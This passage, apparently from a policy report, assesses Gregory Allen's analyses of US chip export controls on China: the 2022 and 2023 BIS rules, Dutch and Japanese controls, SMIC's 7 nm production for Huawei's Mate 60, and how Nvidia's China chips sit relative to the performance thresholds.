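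Allen's third conclusion was that the administration "believes the hype" about AI and its importance for national security. He imagined Washington telling China that AI was the future and "You can't come." The limits affected only a small part of the chip market in 2022, but he expected officials to hold them constant while the best chips improved. If the best chips doubled in performance every two years, a buyer stuck at the 2022 limit would have chips one-eighth as powerful as the best by 2028.

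This conclusion has held up best, since it matches what former officials later told Chivvis and Hsia about the NSC team's thinking. Allen inferred it from the text of the rule. He was thinking of military and economic power and did not mention loss of control.

He was less accurate in expecting the limits to stay constant. Officials planned to revise them every year, and BIS first changed them in October 2023. The gap also depended on later governments wanting to preserve it, and Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which was well above the 2022 limits.

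### Six gaps

Allen called the policy "an astutely targeted step forward", but listed six problems for the government to address:

- Chinese companies could still buy restricted chips for their data centers abroad and smuggle some of them home.
- BIS had left leading Chinese AI chip designers such as Cambricon off the Entity List and was too slow to add companies.
- China could develop its own alternatives, or gain leverage over the rest of the world by dominating older chips, which are still essential in cars, aircraft and household appliances.
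- DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, might be funding open-source chip technology that China could use freely.
- The United States had consulted its allies but acted without them.
- BIS did not have the money, staff or intelligence support to enforce the controls.

In discussing the Entity List, Allen overstated a new power when he wrote that BIS could now effectively block exports to any Chinese organization within 60 days. The power involved the Unverified List, which names foreign companies that American officials have been unable to check. The press release announcing the rule, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), described two stages. If the Chinese government had not allowed an inspection within 60 days of the request, BIS would add the company to the Unverified List. Moving it to the Entity List would take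 another 60-day process. BIS could use this route only when the Chinese government obstructed an inspection, so Beijing could avoid the penalty by letting inspectors in.

### "Strangling with an intent to kill"

Allen wrote that Washington had begun "strangling large segments of the Chinese technology industry—strangling with an intent to kill." In its press release, BIS instead called its actions "targeted updates" to limit China's access to high-end chips with military uses. It cited concerns about weapons, military planning and surveillance, and acknowledged in the rule that the same chipmaking equipment had great commercial value.

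Some of what BIS did supports Allen's description. Cutting off spare parts and repairs threatened factories that were already running, and Allen was right that this went beyond keeping China from advancing. BIS also wrote that China's ability to make such chips would be contrary to American interests, so it objected to the factories as well as to their military customers. The ban on parts for even very old chipmaking equipment is hard to explain as a narrow military measure.

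Officials also said openly that they wanted to do more than stop particular weapons. In a public briefing on October 13, BIS tied the controls to Sullivan's call for the largest possible lead, according to *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Commerce Secretary Raimondo called the rule a defensive strategy to keep China from "getting to the next step", in an interview quoted in *A Seismic Shift*. Estevez later said the purpose was to slow China down. In these three statements, officials spoke of holding China back, but not of destroying an industry.

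"Large segments" is the weakest part of the phrase. Chinese factories making older chips, which were most of China's output, could still buy many American machines. Chinese customers could still buy many American processors, and foreign-owned factories could hope for licenses. Allen himself wrote that the controls hit a limited set of targets and that the chip limits covered a small part of the market. His words describe fairly well what BIS did to SMIC's 14 nm factory, to the most advanced factories of the memory maker YMTC, and to Chinese companies trying to build their own equipment. Applied to the technology industry as a whole, they go beyond both the rule and the government's stated aims.

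The administration's "intent" was also Allen's inference. He often wrote as if speaking for the administration, putting phrases such as "enough is enough" in quotation marks although no official had said them. This made a technical rule easier to understand, but a reader could easily mistake his interpretation for the government's words.

### How the predictions fared

Allen wrote that Washington was trying to put SMIC's 14 nm production line and YMTC's most advanced factories out of business. He said that without American support and parts they "may be forced to slow or halt production", and he called the restrictions a "devastating blow" to China's makers of advanced chips.

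At first it looked as if he might be right. According to *A Seismic Shift*, foreign equipment suppliers began withdrawing their staff from Chinese factories, and ASML reportedly told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the rule. At least 43 senior executives of Chinese chip companies were American citizens and might have to choose between their jobs and their citizenship or residence. Apple reportedly suspended a plan to buy memory chips from YMTC.

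But both SMIC and YMTC survived. In August 2023, Huawei began selling a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC, a more advanced chip than those Allen thought Washington was trying to stop SMIC from making. SMIC had reportedly made its earlier 7 nm chips with tools meant for 14 nm, so the controls had clearly not put those tools out of use.

The paper contains much of the explanation. Allen had warned that Chinese companies were hoarding equipment and that the allies had not joined. He had also identified the route Huawei took, which was to design a chip in China and manufacture it there on older machines, but he wrongly believed the equipment controls had closed that route. Tudor Brown, a former SMIC director quoted in *A Seismic Shift*, was closer to right. He thought the United States would slow China down "for two to five years, not 10".

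Allen's prediction about the Entity List was more accurate. He told readers not to be surprised if BIS soon added Cambricon and every other significant Chinese chip designer. BIS added Cambricon, along with YMTC, in December 2022, and two other prominent designers, Biren and Moore Threads, in October 2023. Allen had recommended adding such companies, but officials were probably already working on it, since he also reported that Congress and the White House were frustrated at how slowly BIS was adding Chinese companies.

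### Who took up the paper

Allen's colleagues adopted his framework almost immediately. *A Seismic Shift* credits him for its list of the rule's four objectives, which are his four chokepoints in the same order. It changes his language, saying that the controls would "limit" access to AI chips and "stifle" advanced manufacturing, and does not mention killing. It also wrongly describes the restriction on equipment parts as a ban on the American chips needed to build the machines, when the restriction covered parts of every kind. Reinsch left the details of the rule to the experts and recommended Allen's "excellent detailed summary" of what it meant for AI.

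Praise from within CSIS is limited evidence of influence, but the trade press used the paper too. Export Compliance Daily's *With New Controls, Job of BIS Growing 'Exponentially' Harder*, written for companies that have to follow the rules, was almost entirely about Allen's paper. It repeated the "strangling" phrase, most of his six gaps, and his claim about blocking exports within 60 days. That claim could have misled exporters about how fast BIS could act.

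Lawyers needed Allen's account less. Arnold & Porter and Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* began with the legal changes, such as new list entries and foreign direct product rules. Allen organized his account around what a Chinese company would try next, which was easier for readers without legal training to follow.

His 2023 interview with The Wire China and 2025 Senate testimony are evidence that people wanted his opinion, but not that any member of Congress had adopted the four chokepoints from his paper.

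The imagery of strangling was familiar in China before Allen wrote. He noted that the Chinese term for a chokepoint technology is sometimes translated as "stranglehold", so a Chinese official or newspaper could have accused Washington of strangling the country's chip industry without getting the word from CSIS.

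## Bringing Japan and the Netherlands into the controls

Allen had listed the absence of allies as one of six gaps in the October 2022 policy. The gap was widest in chipmaking equipment. The rule stopped American companies from supplying China's most advanced factories, but those factories could still order from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

### How equipment controls leak

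BIS had singled out 11 kinds of advanced machine for which China had no foreign substitute. In CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, published on March 1, 2023, Allen and Emily Benson explained why this might not last. American companies dominated deposition, etching and inspection. Dutch and Japanese companies saw little point in challenging them, because a new machine could cost billions of dollars to develop and win few customers. Once BIS shut the Americans out, a foreign rival could replace them in China, which officials call backfilling. Having the Chinese market for these machines to itself might repay the rival's development costs, and it could then take customers from American companies elsewhere with its new machines.

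Allen and Benson thought China would need decades to replace the American machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. They gave no source for either estimate, and the shorter one is hard to reconcile with the development costs they described. Backfilling was a real danger even if it would have taken longer, but Washington would then have had more time to negotiate.

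Lithography was a more immediate problem because the leading suppliers were already foreign. In 2019, Dutch and Japanese companies had more than 99 percent of the world market for steppers and scanners, the main lithography machines. Allen and Benson also wanted Germany and South Korea to join the controls, because German companies make key components for chipmaking machines and South Korea has a small but capable equipment industry.

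### Allen's warnings

Allen made the case for a general audience in TIME on November 17, 2022, in *The Only Way the U.S. Can Win the Tech War with China*. He called the October controls "fundamentally unilateral" and compared the risk with a British mistake in 1946, when Britain's jet engine makers, short of money after the war, sold the Soviet Union 25 Rolls-Royce Nene engines and a license to make more. The Soviets promised to use them only in civilian aircraft, then copied the engine and built the MiG-15 fighter around it. In the Korean War, MiG-15s shot down so many American aircraft that the United States had to ground its bombers for a time. Allen wrote that the episode helped persuade Western governments to coordinate their controls on commercial goods with military uses.

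The comparison shows that one ally can undo another's restrictions, but chipmaking equipment is harder to copy than a jet engine. Allen had stressed in October that chip factories depend on their equipment suppliers for engineers and spare parts. China would therefore gain mostly from continued Dutch and Japanese sales and service, which those governments could still stop.

Allen thought Japan and the Netherlands might hesitate to join because China could reward or punish foreign suppliers. China bought 29 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2021, up from 15.6 percent in 2016. He also expected Chinese spying on allied companies to make their governments more receptive to the controls.

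The administration already knew about the risk Allen described. His article quoted Estevez as expecting an agreement soon, and in 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended that Washington work with the Dutch and Japanese governments toward a presumption of denial for advanced lithography machines.

The Japanese and Dutch governments had both announced controls by the time Allen testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. His statement of April 13, 2023, *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, expanded his four chokepoints into five elements. The new element, which he covered in one line, was to keep China from replacing American technology through partnerships with US allies.

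Most of the testimony was about how China uses AI for surveillance and warfare. Allen warned, for example, that a Chinese early-warning system might falsely report an American attack and lead China to strike back. He said the Chinese military had twice refused to discuss the risks of military AI with the Pentagon.

Allen's main recommendation was to strengthen enforcement at BIS, whose analysts worked mostly with Google searches and Excel and whose databases routinely crashed. He asked for another $44.6 million a year. Allen considered equipment the easiest chokepoint to police, because the machines are large and expensive and need servicing, and he thought China evaded the controls on chips most flagrantly. But stronger American enforcement could not stop Chinese companies from legally buying Dutch and Japanese machines, which they were doing when he testified.

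### The agreement of January 2023

Dutch and Japanese officials were in Washington on January 27, 2023, for talks led by Jake Sullivan. A White House spokesman confirmed the talks but would not say whether they had produced a deal, according to Fortune (2023). The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access* reported that they had produced a deal covering at least some DUV lithography machines.

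The three governments published no terms, and some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because they still had details to settle. The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) told clients that the Netherlands and Japan would draft their own measures instead of copying the American rules. ASML said it could not yet estimate the effect on its business.

Allen and Benson tried to work out the terms of the deal from Dutch and Japanese market positions, the design of the October rule, and Dutch law. People who knew about the deal had confirmed that it restricted advanced lithography and ruled out backfilling, but Allen and Benson had to infer which machines it covered.

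Allen and Benson assumed that Washington wanted to withhold the machines China needed to make chips at 16 nm or below. EUV machines were certain to be included, and the oldest machines in use, which date from the 1980s, were too primitive to matter. This left three kinds of DUV machine. They chose the most advanced, argon fluoride immersion, which prints finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the silicon. CSET and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had both named EUV and immersion machines as the ones to withhold. A narrow limit would also make it easier to bring in the rest of Europe.

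The law was a harder problem because most allied controls follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries agree on a common list of goods to control. The list's lithography entry covered EUV but not immersion machines, and its formula did not account for multi-patterning. Changing the list requires every member's consent, so Russia, as a member, can block any change.

Allen and Benson expected the Dutch to use Article 4 of the European Union's export regulation, which allows a member state to require licenses for unlisted goods that may help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles to carry them. They suggested that BIS had emphasized China's nuclear weapons research partly to remind the Dutch of this power. The Dutch cabinet could use Article 4 without a parliamentary vote, although ASML expected that parliament would have to pass new laws.

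The Dutch trade minister announced her government's plans on March 8, 2023, and Japan followed later that month. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*, by Allen, Benson and Margot Putnam, describes both countries' plans, so readers can check most of the inference.

| Question | Allen and Benson's inference | The rules as published |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | EUV and argon fluoride immersion machines | Japan: argon fluoride machines or better. Netherlands: the more advanced immersion machines |
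| Other equipment | Nothing that would replace withheld American machines, and possibly much more | Japan: 23 types in all, including deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection tools |
| Dutch legal basis | Article 4, on weapons | Articles 9 and 10, on public security and human rights |
| Treatment of China | Stricter for Chinese-owned factories than for foreign-owned ones | No country named; licenses required for all destinations |
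| Start | After some months | Japan: July 2023. Netherlands: September 2023 |

Allen and Benson were right about the kinds of equipment and right that the Dutch government did not need new legislation, but wrong about the legal basis, which was broader than they expected. Article 9 let the government aim to avoid unwanted dependence on other countries and keep the Dutch lead in technology, as well as to prevent military use. Unlike Article 4, it also required the government to notify the European Commission.

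The Dutch rule covered less lithography equipment than they expected. It left out ASML's less advanced immersion machines until September 2024, although BIS had restricted some of them itself in October 2023. The ownership distinction is harder to check. The Dutch minister called her policy "country-neutral", but officials would consider each machine's buyer and destination, so they could treat a Chinese-owned factory more strictly without a published rule.

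Kevin Wolf told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the agreement would still let Dutch and Japanese citizens help Chinese factories make advanced chips. He said neither government would have an equivalent of the Entity List or specifically restrict supplies for China's toolmakers. Reuters reported that Japan would not presume denial of license applications.

The delay gave Chinese factories time to stock up. According to a Financial Times analysis of customs data, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Allen and Benson had written that the United States acted alone in October 2022 partly because Chinese companies were buying as fast as they could. But they did not warn that the companies would do the same while the allies wrote their rules, and they said the deal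 had "bought years of time".

### What allied laws allow

By 2025 Washington wanted more from its allies, and it was unclear whether their laws or their reluctance stood in the way. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, compared the legal powers of the United States, the European Union and five allied governments, as well as China's. The RAND Corporation, a research organization, helped pay for the study. They distinguished four kinds of control:

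- List-based controls depend on the item. A company needs a license because the machine is on a government list.
- End-user controls depend on the recipient. A company needs a license to sell even an unlisted machine to an organization the government has named.
- End-use controls depend on the purpose. A company needs a license if the buyer will use an unlisted machine for something the government restricts, such as making 14 nm chips.
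- Services controls depend on the help a person provides. An engineer needs a license to repair the machine, even if no controlled parts are involved.

The United States uses all four types of export control against China's advanced chip factories. Its allies mostly limited end-use and services controls to weapons of mass destruction and certain military purposes.

| Government | List-based | End-user | End-use | Services |
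|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EU list plus its own additions | None | WMD, some military uses, cyber-surveillance | WMD, some military uses |
| Germany | EU list plus 20 items of its own | None | Same as the Netherlands | Same as the Netherlands |
| Japan | International lists plus its own additions | Organizations linked to WMD | WMD | WMD |
| South Korea | International lists | Organizations under UN sanctions | WMD | WMD |
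| Taiwan | EU-based list, plus 12 categories of chipmaking equipment for China | Its own entity list | WMD | None in its export control law |

None of the five had a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. Allen and Goldston gave the example of Japan's 2019 decision to require individual licenses for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which Japanese controls did not reach. A Dutch or Japanese toolmaker could in principle avoid its own government's rules in the same way.

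Allen and Goldston's main conclusion was that the law explained only part of the difference. They concluded that effective controls also depend on enforcement capacity and political will. The Netherlands and Japan had restricted equipment in 2023 under laws they already had. Officials from allied governments also told CSIS that, after Russia invaded Ukraine, they had used existing powers for measures they once thought would need new legislation. Germany could add items to its national list, but Bloomberg reported that it was reluctant when American officials asked it in 2024 to stop Carl Zeiss, which makes optical parts for ASML's EUV machines, from sending such parts to China.

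They recommended that allies stop their citizens from supporting advanced chip production in China, adopt restrictions specific to China, and create their own versions of the foreign direct product rule. They also wanted the United States and its allies to raise penalties and spend more on enforcement. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, had paid a $500,000 fine for unlicensed shipments to a Chinese company on the Entity List, about 3 percent of the shipments' value.

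The first recommendation is the most legally doubtful because it would require allies to accept BIS's argument that helping a factory make advanced chips may amount to helping a WMD program. Allen and Goldston called accepting it a political choice, but European governments have not traditionally read their rules that way. Allies could more easily extend their equipment lists, as several had already done.

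### What allies did next

Germany added wafer inspection and dry etching equipment to its national list in July 2024. The Netherlands updated its lithography controls in September 2024 and added controls on measuring and testing equipment from April 2025. Japan restricted technology for the newest type of transistor in 2024, and in January 2025 it announced plans to control 21 more items. These steps brought the allies closer to the American rules, though many sales continued. China bought about half of Japan's chipmaking equipment exports in the first three quarters of 2024.

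South Korea changed its trade law in August 2024 so that it could adopt controls agreed among smaller groups of countries. BIS extended its own authority over South Korean equipment and high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, and by March 2025 South Korea had not used its new power against China's chip industry. In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its entity list, an end-user control that no ally had publicly imposed on Chinese AI or chip companies at the time of Allen and Goldston's report.

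Allied cooperation was still incomplete in 2026. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, singled out Japan's help but argued that the United States still could not slow China much without the allied companies that make memory chips and equipment. The month before, BIS had issued guidance on sales of advanced computing products to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, but this guidance cannot replace allied controls on equipment outside BIS's authority.

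### Who pays

Sojun Park, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that the controls cost some allied economies more than others and that Washington should acknowledge and offset those costs. Japanese officials and companies worried that following the United States would provoke Beijing and hurt firms with many Chinese customers. Benson told the New York Times in January 2023 that the Dutch and Japanese also feared that foreign competitors would take their place in China and eventually erode their technological lead.

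China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned in March 2023 that the Dutch controls would have consequences. China's foreign minister told his Japanese counterpart that Washington had once used bullying to contain Japan's chip industry, and that Japan should not help it do the same to China. South Korea was exposed through its companies' factories in China as well as its exports. Samsung and SK Hynix had invested more than $20 billion in plants there in 2020 and 2021, and after October 2022 they needed American authorizations to keep supplying their advanced Chinese factories with American equipment.

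Allen and Benson answered that the United States had gone first partly to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it refused to bear itself. Trade figures partly support this. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell by more than a third between 2021 and 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. China's total imports of such equipment rose in the summer of 2023, and most of them came from the Netherlands and Japan. In the first years, the allies' toolmakers probably lost less than the Americans did. That could change as the Dutch and Japanese governments restrict more machines, and it does little for South Korean companies with factories in China.

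They also hoped that subsidies for new chip factories in the United States, Europe and Asia would create enough demand to replace lost Chinese orders, though they admitted this would take "more than a few strokes of luck". Japan's trade minister expected little effect on Japanese companies, and Japan promised more money for Rapidus, its new advanced chipmaker. Such subsidies can help a toolmaker whose customers build elsewhere, but they do not protect it from Chinese retaliation.

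Allen and Goldston acknowledged in 2025 that fear of retaliation and lost revenue gave allies good reason to avoid naming China in their rules. But they argued that China had used shell companies to evade narrower American controls before 2022, and that allied controls would fail in the same way unless they covered the whole country. This argument supports stricter rules but doesn't resolve the question of compensation.

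Park adds that Washington's changing policy makes cooperation harder to sustain, citing reports of disagreement within the Trump administration over whether Nvidia should keep selling chips such as the H20 to China. Dutch or Japanese officials considering another restriction have to ask domestic companies to give up Chinese customers while the United States allows Nvidia to pursue them.

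## Huawei's 2023 phone and the October 2023 tightening

On August 29, 2023, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro. Japan's equipment controls were about a month old, the Dutch controls had not yet started, and Commerce Secretary Raimondo was visiting China. The phone had 5G, which American rules had largely kept out of Huawei's phones since 2020, and SMIC had made the phone's main processor at 7 nm. Allen examined the chip in CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, published in October, shortly before BIS updated its rules.

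The 2020 controls had hurt Huawei badly. Its revenue fell 28.5 percent between 2020 and 2021, and in early 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, down from 240 million in 2019. After the launch, analysts with ties to its suppliers reported that it expected to sell 60 million in 2024. Its subsidiary HiSilicon had kept its skill at designing chips, and put the 5G modem on the same chip as the processor, which Apple did not expect to do for another three years. HiSilicon probably used pirated American design software, since Huawei had claimed a breakthrough on its own 14 nm design tools only in March.

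Chinese state media declared that American "extreme suppression" had failed. Allen replied that controls can miss some of their aims without being useless. He was more troubled that officials in Washington seemed surprised. Chinese executives had publicly discussed the coming phone in July, yet in September Jake Sullivan said he needed more information about its chip before he could comment.

### Spare parts and servicing

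The October 2022 rule let SMIC keep the machines it already owned, but officials expected that without American parts and servicing the company would have to close its advanced production lines or switch them to older chips.

BIS still held this view after the phone appeared. A company asked it to allow the usual license exceptions for parts and repairs on machines that exporters had shipped lawfully before October 7, 2022. BIS refused in its October 2023 rule because the machines needed parts to keep working. A few weeks before Allen's December interview, Estevez repeated that losing parts would force SMIC to cut back.

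SMIC had instead improved on its earlier 7 nm mining chips, which lacked the dense on-chip memory that a phone processor needs. Allen's industry sources helped him explain how it did so.

SMIC already had nearly all the machines it needed. Most of a factory's 14 nm equipment, sometimes more than 90 percent, can also be used to make 7 nm chips. Under the Trump administration's 2020 restrictions on SMIC, BIS presumed denial only for items "uniquely required" for nodes of 10 nm and below, which applied to almost nothing except EUV machines. Exporters pointed this out in their license applications, which BIS often approved. The restrictions also did not cover equipment that American companies made in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. SMIC lacked experience, but it had been working on the phone chip's production process since at least early 2020. It received foreign technical advice before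 and after October 2022, though only from non-Americans afterwards.

Other countries also supplied what the United States withheld. Two of Allen's sources said South Korean firms had been instrumental in providing parts, maintenance and advice for American machines. Some American parts may also have reached SMIC illegally. One source called the diversion of parts and materials "rampant", while others blamed third parties and denied that complete machines were being diverted. Allen had no proof either way and asked the government to investigate.

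In December he told The Wire China that parts are difficult to police because a distributor can send a small part somewhere other than the address on the contract, while a seller can easily find out which factory houses a huge machine. He thought cutting off parts could still work if South Korea joined the controls and distributors were watched more closely.

The Mate 60 therefore showed that the United States could not quickly shut down SMIC's advanced production lines on its own. It was weaker evidence about the effect of controls over several years, because SMIC may have been using stockpiled parts and the allied controls had barely begun.

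### How many chips SMIC could make

A few good chips would not have changed much, so Allen tried to estimate how many SMIC could make. One industry source told him that SMIC could process 35,000 wafers (the silicon discs that are cut into chips) a month with FinFET transistors, about a third of them at 7 nm. Other sources said that about half of SMIC's 7 nm chips worked, compared with 76 percent for TSMC at a similar stage in 2017.

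Allen assumed 550 phone processors per wafer. At the reported rates, SMIC could make about 38 million working processors a year:

35,000 ÷ 3 × 12 months × 550 × 0.5 ≈ 38.5 million

That would cover the roughly 20 million phones with the new chip that Huawei expected to sell in 2023, but not the 60 million it hoped to sell in 2024. The paper also gives a much higher figure of 231 million phones a year, which Allen presented as hypothetical because it assumes that SMIC uses all 35,000 wafers for 7 nm chips and that every chip works.

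His estimate that SMIC could make perhaps 10 million AI chips a year also assumes 35,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, three times what his source reported. AI chips are much larger than phone processors, so a single flaw in the silicon wastes more of the wafer.

Cost was less of an obstacle. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* doubted that SMIC could sell 7 nm chips widely at a profit without EUV machines. But Allen calculated that the Chinese government could buy the whole output of 35,000 wafers a month for $4.2 billion a year, at $10,000 per wafer.

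He considered Huawei's AI chips more important than its phone. Two days before the phone went on sale, the chairman of iFlytek said that Huawei's AI processor now matched Nvidia's A100. Chinese university researchers had tested Huawei's Ascend chips a year earlier and found them inferior to Nvidia's on nearly every measure, so the claim needed independent confirmation.

### Was it the worst possible policy?

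Allen's broadest criticism was that Washington had frightened China without depriving it of what it needed. In the paper he wrote that the United States had taken on nearly all the drawbacks of an aggressive policy without getting all the benefits. He made the point more strongly in his December 10 interview with The Wire China, *Gregory Allen on the U.S.-China Tech Rivalry* (2023).

He said a government could reasonably sell China almost everything, because American companies would earn more and spend the money on staying ahead. It could also reasonably sell China almost nothing, so that Chinese companies would lack the tools to replace American technology. But if it kept announcing that it wanted to hold China back while still selling the tools, it would give China both a reason and the means to replace American suppliers. He called this "the worst of all possible worlds" and blamed the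 first Trump administration more than Biden's.

Some of the evidence supports him. By 2021, more than 800 people at YMTC had reportedly spent two years working full time on removing American suppliers. The Chinese government was preparing another $40 billion chip fund and had raised tax deductions for research. SMIC had bought the machines it used to make 7 nm chips.

But the claim depends on how much the American threats changed Chinese behavior. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* quotes a senior American official saying that on a scale of one to ten, China's effort to drop American technology was "already an eleven" before October 2022. An official defending the policy had reason to say so, but some of Allen's own evidence supports the statement. Douglas Fuller of Copenhagen Business School found that Chinese toolmakers raised their share of the home market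 from 8.5 percent in 2020 to 25 percent in the first ten months of 2022. Nearly all of that growth came before the October 2022 rule. It may have been a response to the earlier controls on Huawei and SMIC, or to Chinese industrial policy dating to at least 2014.

Partial controls also brought some benefits. YMTC abandoned its plans for a 232-layer memory chip, at least for a time. Chinese factories could not buy EUV machines, and Allen thought this had limited their ability to make chips more advanced than 7 nm at a competitive price. The EUV ban is a problem for his argument, because it was a narrow restriction within a policy that allowed most other sales. It worked because only one company made the machines and its government agreed to block sales to China.

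Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that China's pursuit of 7 nm with foreign machines was delaying the slower work of building a fully Chinese supply chain. Allen pointed out in the interview that Chinese chipmakers were losing foreign customers, who push suppliers to improve. Governments in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea had used export sales to decide which firms deserved subsidies. Without that test, Chinese officials would find it harder to tell good firms from corrupt ones, although their companies have a huge home market.

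The United States also could not have effectively limited its sales to China to almost nothing in 2022. Allen wrote that to shut SMIC's advanced factories, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands would have to cut off many kinds of goods at once, without warning and across all of China. Japan and the Netherlands had not agreed even to a narrower policy.

Allen was right that Washington should not have let SMIC stock up on the machines it planned to restrict, but he did not show that this policy was worse than selling China nearly everything, including EUV machines and Nvidia's best chips.

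### How Nvidia got under the 2022 limits

The update BIS issued on October 17, 2023 dealt more with Nvidia than with Huawei. The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it reached both the performance limit of 4,800 and the connection limit of 600 gigabytes per second, so a company could avoid the restriction by slowing the connection and leaving the processor unchanged.

Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800, its versions of the A100 and H100 for China. The Congressional Research Service lists a chip-to-chip connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second for both. According to Allen, Chinese developers reportedly lost only 10 to 30 percent of performance when training large AI models on these chips. He told The Wire China that the Chinese internet company Tencent thought it had bought enough of them to last several years.

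BIS also had trouble with the score itself. Companies complained that the 2022 rule multiplied bit length by "operations" per second without defining an operation. BIS worked with its technical advisory committee to replace this with total processing performance:

**Total processing performance = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length**

A multiply-accumulate operation, the basic calculation in a neural network, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Chip companies usually count it as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. If a company's published speed already counts them this way, one can multiply that speed directly by the bit length. BIS ignores the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros in the data.

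The second measure is new:

**Performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimeters**

The area includes only silicon made with non-planar transistors, in practice 16 nm and below.

Nvidia lists the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its area is 826 square millimeters, so its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04. The A800 has the same processor and scores. The H800 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has an area of 814 square millimeters, so its total processing performance is 15,824 and its performance density is 19.4.

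The H20, which Nvidia announced after the update, performs 148 trillion operations per second, according to specifications reported at the time, so its total processing performance is 148 × 16 = 2,368. It uses the same silicon as the H100 with many of the computing cores switched off, so its area is still 814 square millimeters and its performance density falls to 2.9.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
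|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.04 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.04 | 400 | Below the limit | Restricted |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | Below the limit | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 (reported) | Below the limit | Below the limit |

### What the 2023 thresholds changed

Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the press release for the update, announced that BIS had dropped the connection speed and kept the old performance limit. The new rule sorts data-center chips into three groups:

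- **Restricted:** a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, or 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92. BIS would presume denial for China.
- **Notification:** a total processing performance from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The seller must notify BIS, which decides within 25 days whether the sale can go ahead or needs a license.
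- **Unrestricted:** anything below those limits, unless another rule applies, such as an Entity List restriction on the buyer.

If a company cut the A100's design into three equal chips to avoid the performance limit, each would have a total processing performance of 1,664, far below 4,800, and a buyer could install three in place of one. But each would still have a density of 6.04, above the limit of 5.92, so BIS would restrict it. That density limit is suited to catching divided chips because a chip of about 811 square millimeters with a density of 5.92 would reach 4,800, and Nvidia's largest chips are about that size.

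CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, by Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher of its economics program, says that BIS lowered the performance limit from 4,800 to 1,600. That rule would have banned the H20, which scores 2,368. The rule BIS adopted is much less strict because it applies the 1,600 threshold only in combination with performance density.

Once BIS stopped restricting chips by the speed of their links to other chips, Nvidia could also give the H20 fast links. The H20's reported link speed is higher than the A100's, although its processor is less than half as powerful.

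### The H20 and the "gray zone"

Allen described the new rule to The Wire China as a "black zone" of prohibited chips and a "gray zone" where the Commerce Department could decide case by case. He said the H20 was the best chip possible within the gray zone. BIS might therefore approve a few hundred for a university and refuse thousands for Baidu.

The H20's specifications do not support this. Export Compliance Daily gives the same two notification ranges as above, and the H20 falls outside both. Its total processing performance of 2,368 is below the 2,400 minimum for one range. That exceeds the 1,600 minimum for the other, but the chip's density of 2.9 is below that range's minimum of 3.2. Nvidia had designed the chip to fall just below the gray zone, so it did not have to notify BIS before an ordinary sale.

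Nvidia's other two new chips for China also avoided the gray zone. The L20 has a total processing performance of about 1,912 and a density of 3.1, just under the 3.2 limit. The L2 is denser, at about 5.2, but its total processing performance of 1,544 is below the 1,600 limit. Each of the three chips has a figure so close to a limit that coincidence is unlikely.

Allen was still right that the government could stop H20 sales, but it would have to add a new requirement. The Trump administration did so in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that the chip needed a license, but reversed itself that summer. If the H20 had been in the gray zone, BIS could have blocked it from the beginning through the 25-day review.

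He also said that nobody claimed the H20 was as good as the H800. The H20's score for raw processing power was about 15 percent of the H800's. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that Nvidia designed the H20 for running finished AI models and for fast access to memory, and neither of BIS's scores measures memory speed.

### Dutch immersion machines

A separate rule issued the same day covered more types of chipmaking equipment. Its most important change for SMIC concerned ASML's immersion lithography machines. The Dutch government had restricted only the more advanced ones, which SMIC did not need for 7 nm.

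BIS claimed authority over some of the others through their American parts. Normally, it controls a foreign product going to China only if American content makes up more than 25 percent of its value. In October 2023 it lowered that threshold to zero for certain immersion machines, so a single American part was enough. The machines differ mainly in how precisely they align each layer of a chip with the one below, which multi-patterning depends on. The Dutch rule covered machines accurate to 1.5 nm or better, and BIS added those accurate to between 1.5 and 2.4 nm.

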